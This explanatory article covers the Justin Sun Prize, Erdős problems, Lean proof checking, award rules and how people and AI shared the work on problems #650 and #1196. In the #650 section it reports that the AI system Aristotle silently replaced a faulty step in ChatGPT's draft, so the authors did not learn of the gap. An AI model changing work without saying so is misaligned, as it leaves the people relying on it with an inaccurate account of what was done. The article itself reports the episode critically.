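# The November 2026 Justin Sun Prize awards for work on two Erdős problems

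## What are Erdős problems, and what is a computer-checked proof?

On 16 November 2026, the Office of Justin Sun announced new recipients of the Justin Sun Prize in *Justin Sun Prize Recognizes New Work on Two Erdos Problems* (2026). The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun had founded the prize two months earlier. It pays for mathematical solutions that come with a computer-checked proof, and the November awards went to work on two problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

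### Erdős and his questions

Erdős (1913–1996) worked mostly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging finite collections of things. For years at a time he lived out of a suitcase and stayed with friends, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He left many problems scattered through his more than 1,500 papers and his letters to other mathematicians.

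Many Erdős problems can be stated in a sentence or two. For example, if the reciprocals of a set of positive whole numbers (1/2 for 2, 1/3 for 3 and so on) add up to a total that grows without limit, must the set contain evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23? Erdős offered $5,000 for an answer.

In an essay that the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* paraphrases, Erdős argued that a good problem can "isolate an essential difficulty in a particular area", so that mathematicians can measure their progress against it. He also thought it was hard to tell whether an innocent-looking problem was a "marshmallow", which gives a few moments of enjoyment, or an "acorn", which needs new ideas and grows into a theory.

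Erdős offered money for solutions to hundreds of his problems, usually from about $25 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard he thought the problem was. Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* traces this kind of reward to the cafés of early twentieth-century Poland, where mathematicians would stake a bottle of wine or a good meal on a new question. In 1974 Erdős paid his first large sum, $1,000, to Endre Szemerédi, who decades later won the Abel Prize mainly for work that grew out of that solution. A $10,000 reward for proofs about the gaps between consecutive prime numbers went to five mathematicians after Erdős had died. His friend Ronald Graham, who looked after the money, thought that offer a bit rash and ended up paying half of it himself.

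Lipton (2020), in *Ron Graham, 1935–2020*, recalls Graham telling him that for years winners framed their cheques instead of cashing them. After colour photocopiers arrived in the 1970s, winners began to cash the cheque and frame a copy.

The Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems* sets out the terms on which the foundation now honours the rewards Erdős offered. Erdős must have documented the reward in one of his own publications, and the solution must have appeared in a reputable peer-reviewed journal. Even then, the foundation has no legal duty to pay. A computer-checked proof that no journal has published would not qualify for a reward under these terms. The Justin Sun Prize is a separate scheme.

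### The Erdős problems database

Until recently nobody had gathered the problems in one place. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began doing so in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. He started by putting a couple of hundred on a website, erdosproblems.com, and thought perhaps nobody else would use it. Mathematicians now usually cite an Erdős problem by its number on the site, such as "#728".

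The catalogue reflects Bloom's judgement in several ways. Bloom aims to include the interesting problems and leaves out, for example, most passing questions at the end of a technical argument. He includes some questions that other people first asked and Erdős liked to repeat. He also rewords problems where he finds Erdős's phrasing hard to follow. Where Erdős named different sums for the same problem, the site shows the highest. (To the question of whether he will pay the prize himself, Bloom's answer is "No.")

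Willems charts the database's public data in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. In the latest available count, from 17 October 2026, the database held 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not. Each problem has one of the following labels.

| Label | Meaning | Problems | With a solution in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Someone has shown that the claim is true | 336 | 183 |
| Disproved | Someone has shown that the claim is false | 139 | 97 |
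| Solved | Someone has settled the question in another way, for instance by finding the quantity it asks for | 101 | 33 |
| Open | The site knows of no solution, and no finite computation could supply one | 593 | – |
| Falsifiable | Unresolved, but a finite counterexample would disprove it | 25 | – |
| Verifiable | Unresolved, but a finite example would prove it | 7 | – |
| Decidable | Only a finite check remains | 8 | – |
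| Independent, not provable or not disprovable | The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the claim, or cannot settle it in one direction | 12 | – |

The last column concerns Lean, the proof-checking language described below. Many problems have a *statement* in Lean, which is only a translation of the question. A *solution* in Lean is a proof or disproof that the software has accepted. A little over half of the resolved problems have a solution in Lean. Five problems labeled unresolved also have one, because contributors can record a Lean solution before a human has reviewed it and changed the label.

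The labels are summaries, and some are debatable. For example, someone may prove a claim for all sufficiently large numbers but leave a finite but enormous computation for the rest. Bloom called such cases "somewhat of a matter of taste" in a February 2026 message in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users.

The label "open" means that the site knows of no solution, but one may already exist. Bloom therefore tells visitors to search the literature before putting much effort into a problem. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for #333 and announced it as a first. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures labeled "open", and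 published the results in January 2026. The team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

The label also goes out of date quickly. In August 2026 Bloom picked 68 hard open problems for a test that the research group Epoch AI (2026) runs on AI systems. Epoch AI has since listed 17 of them as solved.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose for other mathematicians, who fill in the small steps and judge whether the argument holds. This checking takes experts time, and referees sometimes miss errors. Lean is a programming language in which the author spells out a proof so fully that a computer can check it. According to its reference manual, Lean began as a project that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Writing a statement or a proof in such a language is called formalization.

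A very small example shows the parts. The claim is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. So let a = 2m and b = 2n. Then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice the whole number m + n, and that finishes the proof. In Lean 4, in the manner of Lean's official tutorial, it might look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m : Nat, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n : Nat, b = 2 * n) :
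    ∃ k : Nat, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines, up to `:= by`, are the formal statement. They introduce two natural numbers, a and b. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so `ha` is the assumption that a is twice some number m, and `hb` is the same assumption about b. The claim, on the third line, is that there is a number k with a + b = 2k.

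The proof takes up the other three lines. The first `obtain` unpacks the assumption about a into a number m and the fact `hm`, that a = 2m. The second does the same for b, with n and `hn`. The last line gives m + n as the required k and then justifies the choice. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then uses `Nat.mul_add`, a fact from Lean's own library, to expand 2(m + n) into 2m + 2n. The two sides of the equation are now identical, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the author had used m × n instead, the rewriting would have failed and Lean would have reported an error at that line.

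Commands like `obtain` and `rw` are called tactics. They are convenient, but some are complicated and any of them could contain a bug. Every tactic therefore has to produce a proof term, which is a complete record of the reasoning in Lean's core logic. A small, separate program called the kernel checks that term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot get a faulty term accepted.

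The check is mechanical. Programming languages sort data into types: 7 is a whole number, "seven" is a piece of text, and the computer reports an error if a program confuses them. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works through it and confirms that it has the type the theorem declares. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept small so that people can trust it. Users can write proofs with elaborate tools, then check the finished proof with a program that does not depend on those tools. The core logic is also simple enough for other programmers to write their own kernels and compare the results.

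Proofs in Lean can rely on three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. An author can also write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing. Lean treats `sorry` as an extra axiom that lets the author assume the missing result, so a serious check has to look for it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind Epoch AI's test, Adamczewski and Bloom reject any submission that uses an axiom beyond the standard three.

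The placeholder `sorry` also has a legitimate use in stating unsolved problems. *Formal Conjectures*, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains, contains such problems as formal statements with `sorry` where the proof should go. Anyone who replaces the `sorry` with a proof that the kernel accepts has proved the formal statement, but the library's maintainers warn that a formal statement can differ subtly from the original question.

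Most serious work in Lean also relies on Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems that volunteers have built over years. Mathlib already contains the fact about even numbers under the name `Even.add`, so an author who needs it can cite it in a few characters. A research paper can cite any known theorem in one line, but if a theorem has not yet been proved in Lean, an author working in Lean must prove it there first. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the argument used a deep result that Mathlib did not have.

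### What a language model can do here

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help at several points, and people used AI at all of them for #728. The problem concerns divisibility among factorials (products such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). Barreto and his friend Liam Price had been using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to search for proofs, giving it Erdős problems in batches. They noticed that it made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. By 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had produced a solution to #728.

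Barreto then used Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, to turn the solution into a Lean proof. A computer could check this proof, but few people would want to read it, so Sothanaphan (2026) translated it back into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, and had ChatGPT do the writing, as Quanta Magazine reports. Sothanaphan describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system acting autonomously, although people chose the problem, wrote the prompts and passed the work from one program to the next.

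The search can also take place in Lean from the start. In the simplest version, described in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, a model writes some proof steps, Lean checks them, and the error messages go into the model's next attempt. This repeats until Lean accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out. DeepMind's researchers also built a much more elaborate version, with a second AI system to fill gaps and a shared pool of partial proofs that other models rank. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the simple version, tested afterwards, also solved all nine of the Erdős problems that the full system had solved, but at a higher cost.

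If the model works in ordinary language and nobody formalizes the result, a person still has to check it. Price repeatedly gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot and asks it to find mistakes, but he says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, so he depends on the few mathematicians willing to look at them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and "no human is going to read it". With a Lean proof, the kernel checks the argument, so a reader can focus on the formal statement, which is three lines long in the case of the even numbers.

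## How does the Justin Sun Prize decide whom to pay?

Justin Sun, the founder of TRON, announced the prize on 16 September 2026. TRON is a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that many computers keep, so anyone can look up a payment. The prize's website bills it as the Nobel Prize of the AI era. *孙宇晨设立“诺贝尔奖” 炸裂全网* (2026), an article from the Chinese-language Sydney news site 今日悉尼, contrasts it with the established awards. Mathematicians can win the Fields Medal only while they are young, and the Abel Prize mostly honours a lifetime's work. A committee picks the winners of both from nominations, often years after the work. Sun's organisers instead publish a list of problems and offer money to whoever solves them. Solvers need no degree or institution, and they may work with AI.

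Between solving a problem and receiving any money, however, there are several more steps, and people make the decisions at most of them.

### From a listed problem to a payment

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The proof is now partway through the prize's process and is a convenient example to follow.

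The process begins with an official list of mathematical problems, which 肖 (2026), in *孙宇晨推出AI诺奖，头像名称全是自己，但第一名没来领671万*, put at 1,022 on 24 September. The reward for the Riemann hypothesis is numbered JSP-000001. The organisers had also published a first batch of 66 results, all of which already had complete Lean proofs. (今日悉尼 calls the 66 results problems, which makes the list look much shorter than it is.) When a result appears in such a batch, its contributors may apply for an award, but they have not yet won one.

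Next, someone has to find a proof and write it in Lean. Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November and published about 17 million lines of Lean code with it, roughly fourteen times as many as in the Lean version of the unit distance proof.

Then other people have to check the code. 中金在线's *黎曼猜想 Lean 证明通过多方独立核验，孙宇晨奖 100 万美元奖励开放申领* (2026), which stays close to the sponsor's own account, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement on 21 November. They confirmed that the code compiled, that several independent proof checkers had accepted it, and that the formal statement matched the standard wording of the Riemann hypothesis. Human readers have to check the last point. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other researchers published records of their own checks, as did MathDB, a mathematical research platform that works with the prize.

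People outside the prize did most of this work. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so experts examined the code within a day of its release. A minor result from the list of 1,022 probably won't attract as much attention, so the organisers or MathDB would have to arrange the checking themselves.

Once the checks were complete, the organisers opened JSP-000001 for claims. Contributors can now apply by following the instructions in the prize's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The organisers pay only people who have applied.

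They then have to settle some questions about the claimant:

- Attribution: who did which part of the work?
- Priority: did somebody else get there first?
- Identity: is the claimant really the person who did it?
- Eligibility: may the organisers legally pay this person? Among other things, they check for sanctions, which bar payments to certain people, organisations and countries.

After these checks comes a period of public notice, when others can object, and the winner then has to accept the award formally.

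The organisers pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens meant to be worth one US dollar each. The recipient can choose USDT on TRON or USDC on Ethereum, another large blockchain. A $300,000 award would arrive as 300,000 tokens, and a recipient who wanted dollars in a bank account would have to exchange them.

By late November, the Riemann proof had reached the open claim step. According to 中金在线, this does not mean the award has been granted or paid.

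### How much is a result worth?

The prize has five tiers. Only the top one has a fixed sum, $1 million per problem. 肖 reports that a committee sets the sum for the other four according to how important it considers the result.

Erdős announced his prize amounts in advance, so anyone working on a $500 problem knew how much a solution would earn. In the four lower tiers of Sun's prize, solvers do not know beforehand how much they will receive. The committee also judges importance instead of difficulty, and a problem may go unsolved for decades yet matter little once someone solves it.

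The standard rule gives 70% of the award to whoever solved the problem and 30% to whoever formalized the solution, regardless of the award's size. A team that does both receives the whole award.

In a pilot with MathDB, the organisers use a different rule. They pay 50% for the solution, 30% for the formalization and 20% for exposition, meaning an account of the proof that other mathematicians can read and learn from. Here are both rules for an award of $1 million:

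| Part of the work | Standard rule (70/30) | MathDB pilot (50/30/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| Formalization | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Exposition | – | $200,000 |
| One team does everything | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The money for exposition comes entirely out of the solver's share, and the formalizer gets the same amount under both rules. A solver who also writes the exposition still receives $700,000, so the pilot rule costs solvers money only if someone else writes it.

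Paying for a readable version seems sensible when an AI system has produced the proof. For Erdős Problem #728, Barreto and Price obtained the solution, Barreto formalized it, and Sothanaphan wrote the readable version. If the award were a hypothetical $10,000, the standard rule would give $7,000 for the solution, $3,000 for the formalization and nothing for the readable version. The pilot rule would give $5,000 for the solution and $2,000 to Sothanaphan.

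The fixed percentages don't suit every case, though. The formalizer gets 30% whether a proof takes an afternoon to formalize, as some do, or more than a million lines of code, as the unit distance proof did. And when an AI system searches for a proof directly in Lean, as DeepMind's does, the solution and the formalization are the same file. If one team ran the system, it takes both shares. If two groups worked on the file together, the organisers have to decide where solving ended and formalizing began.

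### Awarded, claimed, confirmed and paid

Sun's office has used the word "award" for results at quite different stages of this process. The clearest case is the first one.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to 今日悉尼, an unreleased model had coordinated about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, and OpenAI released a 166-page paper with Lean code. Sun launched his prize eight days later. His office said in a September press release that OpenAI "was awarded" $1 million.

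On 24 September, however, 肖 reported that OpenAI had neither claimed the money nor responded. Since the organisers require a claim and then a check of the claimant, OpenAI had only a listed result in the top tier at that point. 今日悉尼 writes that OpenAI turned Sun down, but that is probably too strong, since 肖 describes only a lack of response. OpenAI did say in September that it had no plans to accept a different $1 million for the same problem, from the Clay Mathematics Institute, as IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026) confirms.

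If OpenAI had applied, the organisers would have faced an awkward question of priority. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, said publicly that he and a researcher at Anthropic had already obtained a similar result by a related route and checked it in Lean. He asked whether OpenAI's model had had access to data from relevant conversations. According to 今日悉尼, OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the other group's work, but that it could not completely rule out that related product data had been used in some form in training. Checking the proofs in Lean would not settle the dispute, because Lean can verify whether each proof is correct but not who had the idea first.

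In October, Sun's office announced another group of awards, which it called the first confirmed ones. If that is right, the September award to OpenAI was not confirmed, even if the press release said it was.

On 16 November, the Office of Justin Sun named the recipients for the two Erdős problems. On 25 November, it announced the first confirmed award from the collaboration with MathDB, for a Lean formalization of the Poincaré conjecture (*Justin Sun Prize and MathDB Award First Prize for Lean Formalization*, 2026). Roughly, the conjecture is that a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

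The Poincaré award differs from the others because the mathematics is more than twenty years old. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, in three very compressed papers totalling fewer than 70 pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian later filled in the details in a book of more than 500 pages. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a complete Lean version that mainly follows that book. FrenzyMath, a group that applies AI to mathematics, published it on 28 September and wrote that mathematicians and AI agents had done most of the work within half a month. The group is an obvious candidate for the award, but we can't confirm that it was the recipient from a post published two months earlier.

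An award for the formalization alone avoids the difficulties of applying the 50/30/20 rule to the whole history of the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman solved the conjecture, but he built on Richard Hamilton's earlier work on the Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing out a curved space. Morgan and Tian would have a good case for the exposition share. Perelman turned down $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2010, so he seems unlikely to claim half of Sun's prize.

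| Result | What Sun's office or the organisers announced | Stage reached, as far as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | September: OpenAI "was awarded" $1 million | Listed, with no claim by 24 September |
| October awards | The first confirmed awards | Confirmed |
| Two Erdős problems | 16 November: latest recipients | Recipients named |
| Poincaré formalization | 25 November: first confirmed award with MathDB | Confirmed |
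| Riemann hypothesis | November: $1 million open for claims | Claim open, award not yet granted |

Payment is a further stage, and a press release that names a winner is not evidence that the tokens have been sent. Payment should be the easiest stage for an outsider to verify, because a blockchain transfer leaves a public record, but the outsider needs to know which transfer belongs to which award.

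### Who could receive the rest of the Riemann award?

The reward for the Riemann claim is $1 million, but 中金在线 writes that Alpöge's team could expect $300,000 because formalization earns 30%, which leaves unclear what happens to the other $700,000. Three days later, *數學難題黎曼猜想證明獲核驗 「孫宇晨獎」開放100萬美元獎勵申領* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條, gave the same figure and reason in nearly the same words. The two reports clearly share an origin, so the second does little to confirm the first.

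On the simplest reading, Alpöge's team could receive the remaining $700,000 too. Alpöge announced the proof and the Lean code together, and the standard rule gives the full sum to a team that does both parts. The Lean checks have already made the other $300,000 fairly safe, but the $700,000 depends on whether the organisers credit the same team with the solution.

Claude's part in the work makes it harder to decide whom to pay. According to IT之家, Alpöge wrote on his website that he had steered the work towards the right framework and that Claude was then brilliant in the final stretch. The prize allows people to work with AI, but an AI system cannot pass an identity check or own a share of the money, so the claimant would have to be Alpöge, colleagues who contributed, or perhaps Anthropic, which employs him and built Claude. How they would divide the money might depend on their contracts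 as much as on the prize's rules.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has a similar problem with its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the YouTube channel Numberphile that the institute was still discussing who should get the credit. He considers the money secondary because mathematicians, in his view, want the beauty of the subject and fair recognition for their work. Alpöge has not said whether he will claim the Clay money.

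Other people could also have a claim on part of Sun's $700,000. The priority check exists in case someone else proved the result first or contributed a decisive part. If the organisers applied the MathDB pilot rule, $200,000 of that sum would go to whoever explains the proof. That could well be a different group of mathematicians, who might need years to work through the 17 million lines of Lean code. Readers can't tell from the $300,000 figure which rule applies, because the formalization share is 30% under both.

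(The organisers had earlier said that they planned to offer $1 million each for two results related to the Riemann hypothesis, subject to verification. The second is a separate reward, and not the missing part of the first.)

Nobody receives the $700,000 solution share if no one claims it or if the organisers reject every claim to it.

### How "decentralized" is the prize?

The prize's promoters describe it as "decentralized" and "zero-trust". In computing, a system is decentralized if no single party controls it. In computer security, a zero-trust system checks every request, no matter who sends it. Applied to a prize, the terms suggest that a solver need not rely on the goodwill of Sun or anyone he appoints.

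Outsiders can largely check two parts of the process for themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a Lean proof through the kernel to see whether it passes, without asking the organisers. Sun confirmed on 22 September that the public could also inspect the prize pool on Tronscan, a website that displays transactions on TRON. 今日悉尼 reports that the rules let him add problems and set rewards but not take the money back out. This is an advantage over relying on a sponsor's promise, as Erdős's friends did when they trusted him, and later Graham, to honour his cheques.

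A visible balance does not show whether the pool is large enough, however, because that also depends on how much the organisers owe. By late November they had announced at least $3 million in top-tier rewards, one for Navier–Stokes and two related to the Riemann hypothesis. But four of the five tiers have no fixed sums, so outsiders cannot calculate the rest. Tronscan also covers only TRON, so anyone tracking USDC payments on Ethereum has to look elsewhere.

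People make the remaining decisions. Sun can add problems to the list and attach rewards to them. The committee sets the sum for every award below the top tier. The organisers decide who solved the problem, who came first, whether the claimant is genuine and whether sanctions rule out a payment. A mathematician with a flawless Lean proof could still fail on any of these points, because the kernel doesn't check them. Payment also depends on the private companies that issue USDT and USDC, which can freeze tokens in a particular account.

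All of this is normal and proper for a prize. Somebody has to judge how important a result is and who deserves credit, and an organisation that sent large sums to anonymous accounts without checking for sanctions would soon be in legal trouble. But "zero-trust" is a poor description, because the solver still has to trust the committee, even though Lean removes most of the need to trust the solver's argument.

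The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, works far more slowly and is open about its discretion. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution normally has to appear in a refereed journal of worldwide standing. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must have gained acceptance among mathematicians worldwide, which the institute alone judges. If it decides to consider the solution further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. It keeps the deliberations private and does not have to explain its decisions. Perelman's prize came about eight years after his proof, whereas Sun's organisers opened the Riemann claim within four days of Alpöge's announcement. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute defends its "unhurried" approach and says that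 a proof needs broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness. Lean makes it less necessary to wait for experts to find mistakes. But a delay also gives people time to come forward with earlier work, and the Clay rules explicitly allow the institute to share a prize with someone whose earlier insights were crucial to the solution.

### Why does Sun pay, and what do critics say?

Sun explained his reasons in an essay, summarised by 肖, whose title translates as "Why I set up the Justin Sun Prize". He made his fortune from blockchains, which depend on cryptography and therefore on mathematics, so he thinks some of the money should go back to mathematics. He also mentions that two winners of the 2026 Fields Medals, Hong Wang and Yu Deng, were in his year at Peking University, and he felt that his generation had reached the age to do something. Sun studied history and does not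 expect to prove theorems himself, but he sees his contribution as making sure that the people who prove them are rewarded.

Sun also defends the prize's name. Nobel, Fields and Turing all have prizes named after them, and he argues that an award lasts longer when it is tied to a person's name. The comparison is a little generous to him, because Turing, for instance, died before the Turing Award existed and neither founded it nor paid for it.

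Critics see the prize as an advertisement. The medal has Sun's portrait on the front and is reportedly copper with six grams of gold plating. 肖 compares the prize to other expensive gestures by Sun that made the news, including a $4.56 million lunch with the investor Warren Buffett and a $28 million trip to space. 今日悉尼 adds the $6.2 million he spent in 2024 on an artwork, a banana stuck to a wall, which he then ate in public. 肖 suggests that $1 million may be cheap marketing by comparison, given the headlines about filling the gap left by the missing Nobel Prize in mathematics. The marketing would cost Sun even less if the winner never collected the money.

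The prize also promotes TRON, Sun's own blockchain. Winners can choose to be paid on TRON or Ethereum, and the public can inspect the prize pool on a website for TRON transactions. Reports on how the prize works therefore mention TRON, even when they are critical.

The advertising charge seems hard to dispute, given the portrait and the slogan, but the scheme might be useful even if Sun's motives are what the critics suspect. 今日悉尼 makes a more substantial objection, that putting the prize pool on a blockchain does not give the prize academic credibility. The Nobel Prize built its reputation over a century through independent judgement. Sun's prize has only just begun to confirm awards, and its first big winner was a company that had not asked for the money and was in the middle of a dispute over credit.

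Even 肖, who is mostly sardonic about the prize, thinks Sun has found a real need. AI systems now produce research-level proofs, and somebody has to check whether they are right. A Lean proof provides much of that verification, so it makes sense to pay for formalization as well as solutions. In October, nearly half of the resolved problems in the Erdős problems database still had no solution in Lean. Mathematicians have traditionally won recognition for proving a theorem first, and someone who spends months formalizing another person's theorem may get little for it.

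It is less certain that this prize will produce more formalization. All 66 results in the first batch already had complete Lean proofs when the organisers published them, so paying for those proofs may be fair but cannot have persuaded anyone to write them. Formalization is also becoming much easier. If mathematicians and AI agents can formalize most of the Poincaré conjecture in half a month, $300,000 for formalizing a top-tier result may be far more than the work requires. The incentive would matter more for the hundreds of less famous problems that nobody has formalized yet. But the committee sets the sum for those problems, so someone deciding whether to spend a month on one cannot work out what 30% of that sum will be.

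## How did people and AI share the work honoured in October 2026?

On 5 October 2026, Sun's office announced what it described as the first confirmed awards. They went to three mathematicians for contributions to Erdős problems #369, #457, #469, #650, #1044 and #1196. The recipients were Wouter van Doorn, from Groningen in the Netherlands; Quanyu Tang, from Xi'an Jiaotong University; and Yanyang Li, from Southeast University in Nanjing.

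The prize allows solvers to work with AI, and the work on #650 and #1196 used it in very different ways. For #650, the three recipients wrote a paper together and recorded what each AI system did, including a mistake. For #1196, the first proof came from a single prompt written by someone who is not one of the three recipients.

### Matching numbers to their multiples: #650

The numbers 3, 4 and 6 can each be paired with a different one of their own multiples strictly between 6 and 18. The only multiple of 6 in that range is 12, which is also a multiple of 3 and 4. Pairing 12 with 3 or 4 would leave no multiple for 6, so 12 must be paired with 6. Then 4 can be paired with 8, and 3 with 9.

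Larger sets sometimes have no complete pairing at all. Problem #650 asks how many pairs are always possible, whatever the set and wherever the range lies. In van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, f(m) stands for this guaranteed number when the set has m members and the range is an open interval twice as long as the largest member. ("Open" means that the two endpoints don't count.)

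If the interval is longer than the largest member but less than twice as long, one can guarantee only a single pair, however many numbers the set contains. The new results hold for intervals at least twice but less than three times as long as the largest member. Erdős wrote that "all hell breaks loose" from three times onward.

Erdős and Surányi proved in 1959 that f(m) is at least √m. Erdős and Selfridge later showed that it is at most 2√m when m is a perfect square, which gives a bound of 2√m with the square root rounded up for other values of m. For a set of 100 numbers, then, the guarantee was somewhere between 10 and 20 pairs. Van Doorn and colleagues found the exact answer:

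f(m) = min(m, ⌈2√m⌉)

The brackets mean "round up", and the minimum applies because m numbers cannot form more than m pairs. For 100 numbers the answer is 20, so the old upper bound was right. For 10,000 numbers it is only 200.

Six is the smallest set size for which it may be impossible to match every number with a different multiple. An example is the set 30, 31, 36, 37, 42 and 43 with the open interval from 8,927,042 to 8,927,128, which has length 86, twice the largest member. The row and column headings below are all the multiples of these six numbers in the interval.

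| | 8,927,100 | 8,927,101 |
|---|---|---|
| **8,927,058** | 42 | 43 |
| **8,927,064** | 36 | 37 |
| **8,927,070** | 30 | 31 |

Each number inside the table is the difference between its row and column headings, and divides both. For example, 36 is the difference between 8,927,064 and 8,927,100, and divides both. There are five multiples for six numbers, so at most five of the numbers can have a partner.

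The proof of the upper bound constructs a grid like this for any number of rows and columns. A grid with s rows and t columns holds s × t numbers, which have only s + t multiples between them. Square or nearly square grids have the fewest multiples for the amount of numbers they hold, which gives the 2√m. For example, a 10 by 10 grid holds 100 numbers with 20 multiples. Most of the effort goes into choosing numbers that line up this way, using the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical tool for finding a number that leaves prescribed remainders.

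For the lower bound, the authors show that no set can do worse than a grid. They cut the interval in half. Each number a in the set has at least one multiple in the lower half, and they take the largest, u. The next multiple, u + a, falls in the upper half, except in a special case discussed below. So each number gets a pair of multiples, one from each half. Two different numbers cannot get the same pair, because the difference between the two multiples is the number itself.

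Suppose the set has p multiples in the lower half and q in the upper half. They form only p × q pairs, so the set has at most p × q members. Six numbers therefore need at least five multiples, since four would allow at most 2 × 2 = 4 numbers. In general, any k numbers have at least 2√k multiples between them. A version of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about when one can pair things off, turns this bound into a guarantee about pairs.

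### How ChatGPT and Aristotle contributed

The special case arises when the interval starts at a multiple of the largest number, as in the example with 3, 4 and 6. The largest number then has only one multiple in the interval, at the middle, so the proof reserves that multiple for it. Any smaller number that also divides the middle number needs a different multiple.

It is easy to choose a bad replacement pair. For the set 2, 4 and 15 and the interval from 15 to 45, the proof assigns the middle number, 30, to 15. The number 4 gets the pair 28 and 32 in the usual way. The number 2 would normally get a pair containing 30, but 30 is taken, so the obvious replacement is the multiples of 2 on either side, 28 and 32. But 4 already has that pair, and the counting argument fails if two numbers share one, although the theorem is still true for this set. The published proof instead goes one multiple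 further out on each side and gives 2 the pair 26 and 34. It takes this extra step only when twice the number is smaller than the largest member of the set and does not divide the middle number. Otherwise it uses the multiples on either side. The paper shows that no two numbers can share a pair under this rule.

ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Pro) wrote the first draft of the proof. The draft's overall strategy was right, but in one special case its rule could assign the same pair to two different numbers. The authors had not noticed this error when they gave the draft to Aristotle, which produced a complete Lean proof of 1,116 lines.

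They noticed the gap only then, when they looked more closely at ChatGPT's draft. They describe this as "worrying, but also confusing", because Lean had already accepted a proof of the theorem. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to find out what had happened. Aristotle had replaced ChatGPT's faulty rule with one that worked, and the published paper uses that rule.

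Van Doorn and colleagues write that ChatGPT proposed the strategy first and that Aristotle made the detailed argument rigorous, so saying that ChatGPT helped with the strategy would understate its part. They also write that the exposition and final proofs are "entirely human-written". People wrote the text, but the main idea and the repair came from AI systems, so someone who read only the second statement could easily get the wrong idea of where the proof came from.

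The authors still had to understand Aristotle's repair well enough to explain it, and they shortened the original proofs by about half. They also made the early draft and a note on the gap public, so outsiders can follow the work in unusual detail. They think this way of working still requires human judgement, but relies much less on people checking proofs line by line to make sure they are correct.

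Their experience supports that, but Aristotle repaired the faulty step in the draft without drawing the authors' attention to it, so for a while they had a correct Lean proof and an incorrect prose proof of the same theorem. If Aristotle had only translated the draft, it would have got stuck at that step and the authors would have learned of the gap. Anyone who had trusted the prose because "it has been checked in Lean" would have been wrong.

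### One prompt and eight authors: #1196

Problem #1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Erdős measured a primitive set by adding up 1/(n log n) over its members, where log is the natural logarithm. For example, 2 contributes about 0.72 and 3 contributes about 0.30. The primes form a primitive set with a total of about 1.64. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician now at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no primitive set of numbers above 1 has a larger total.

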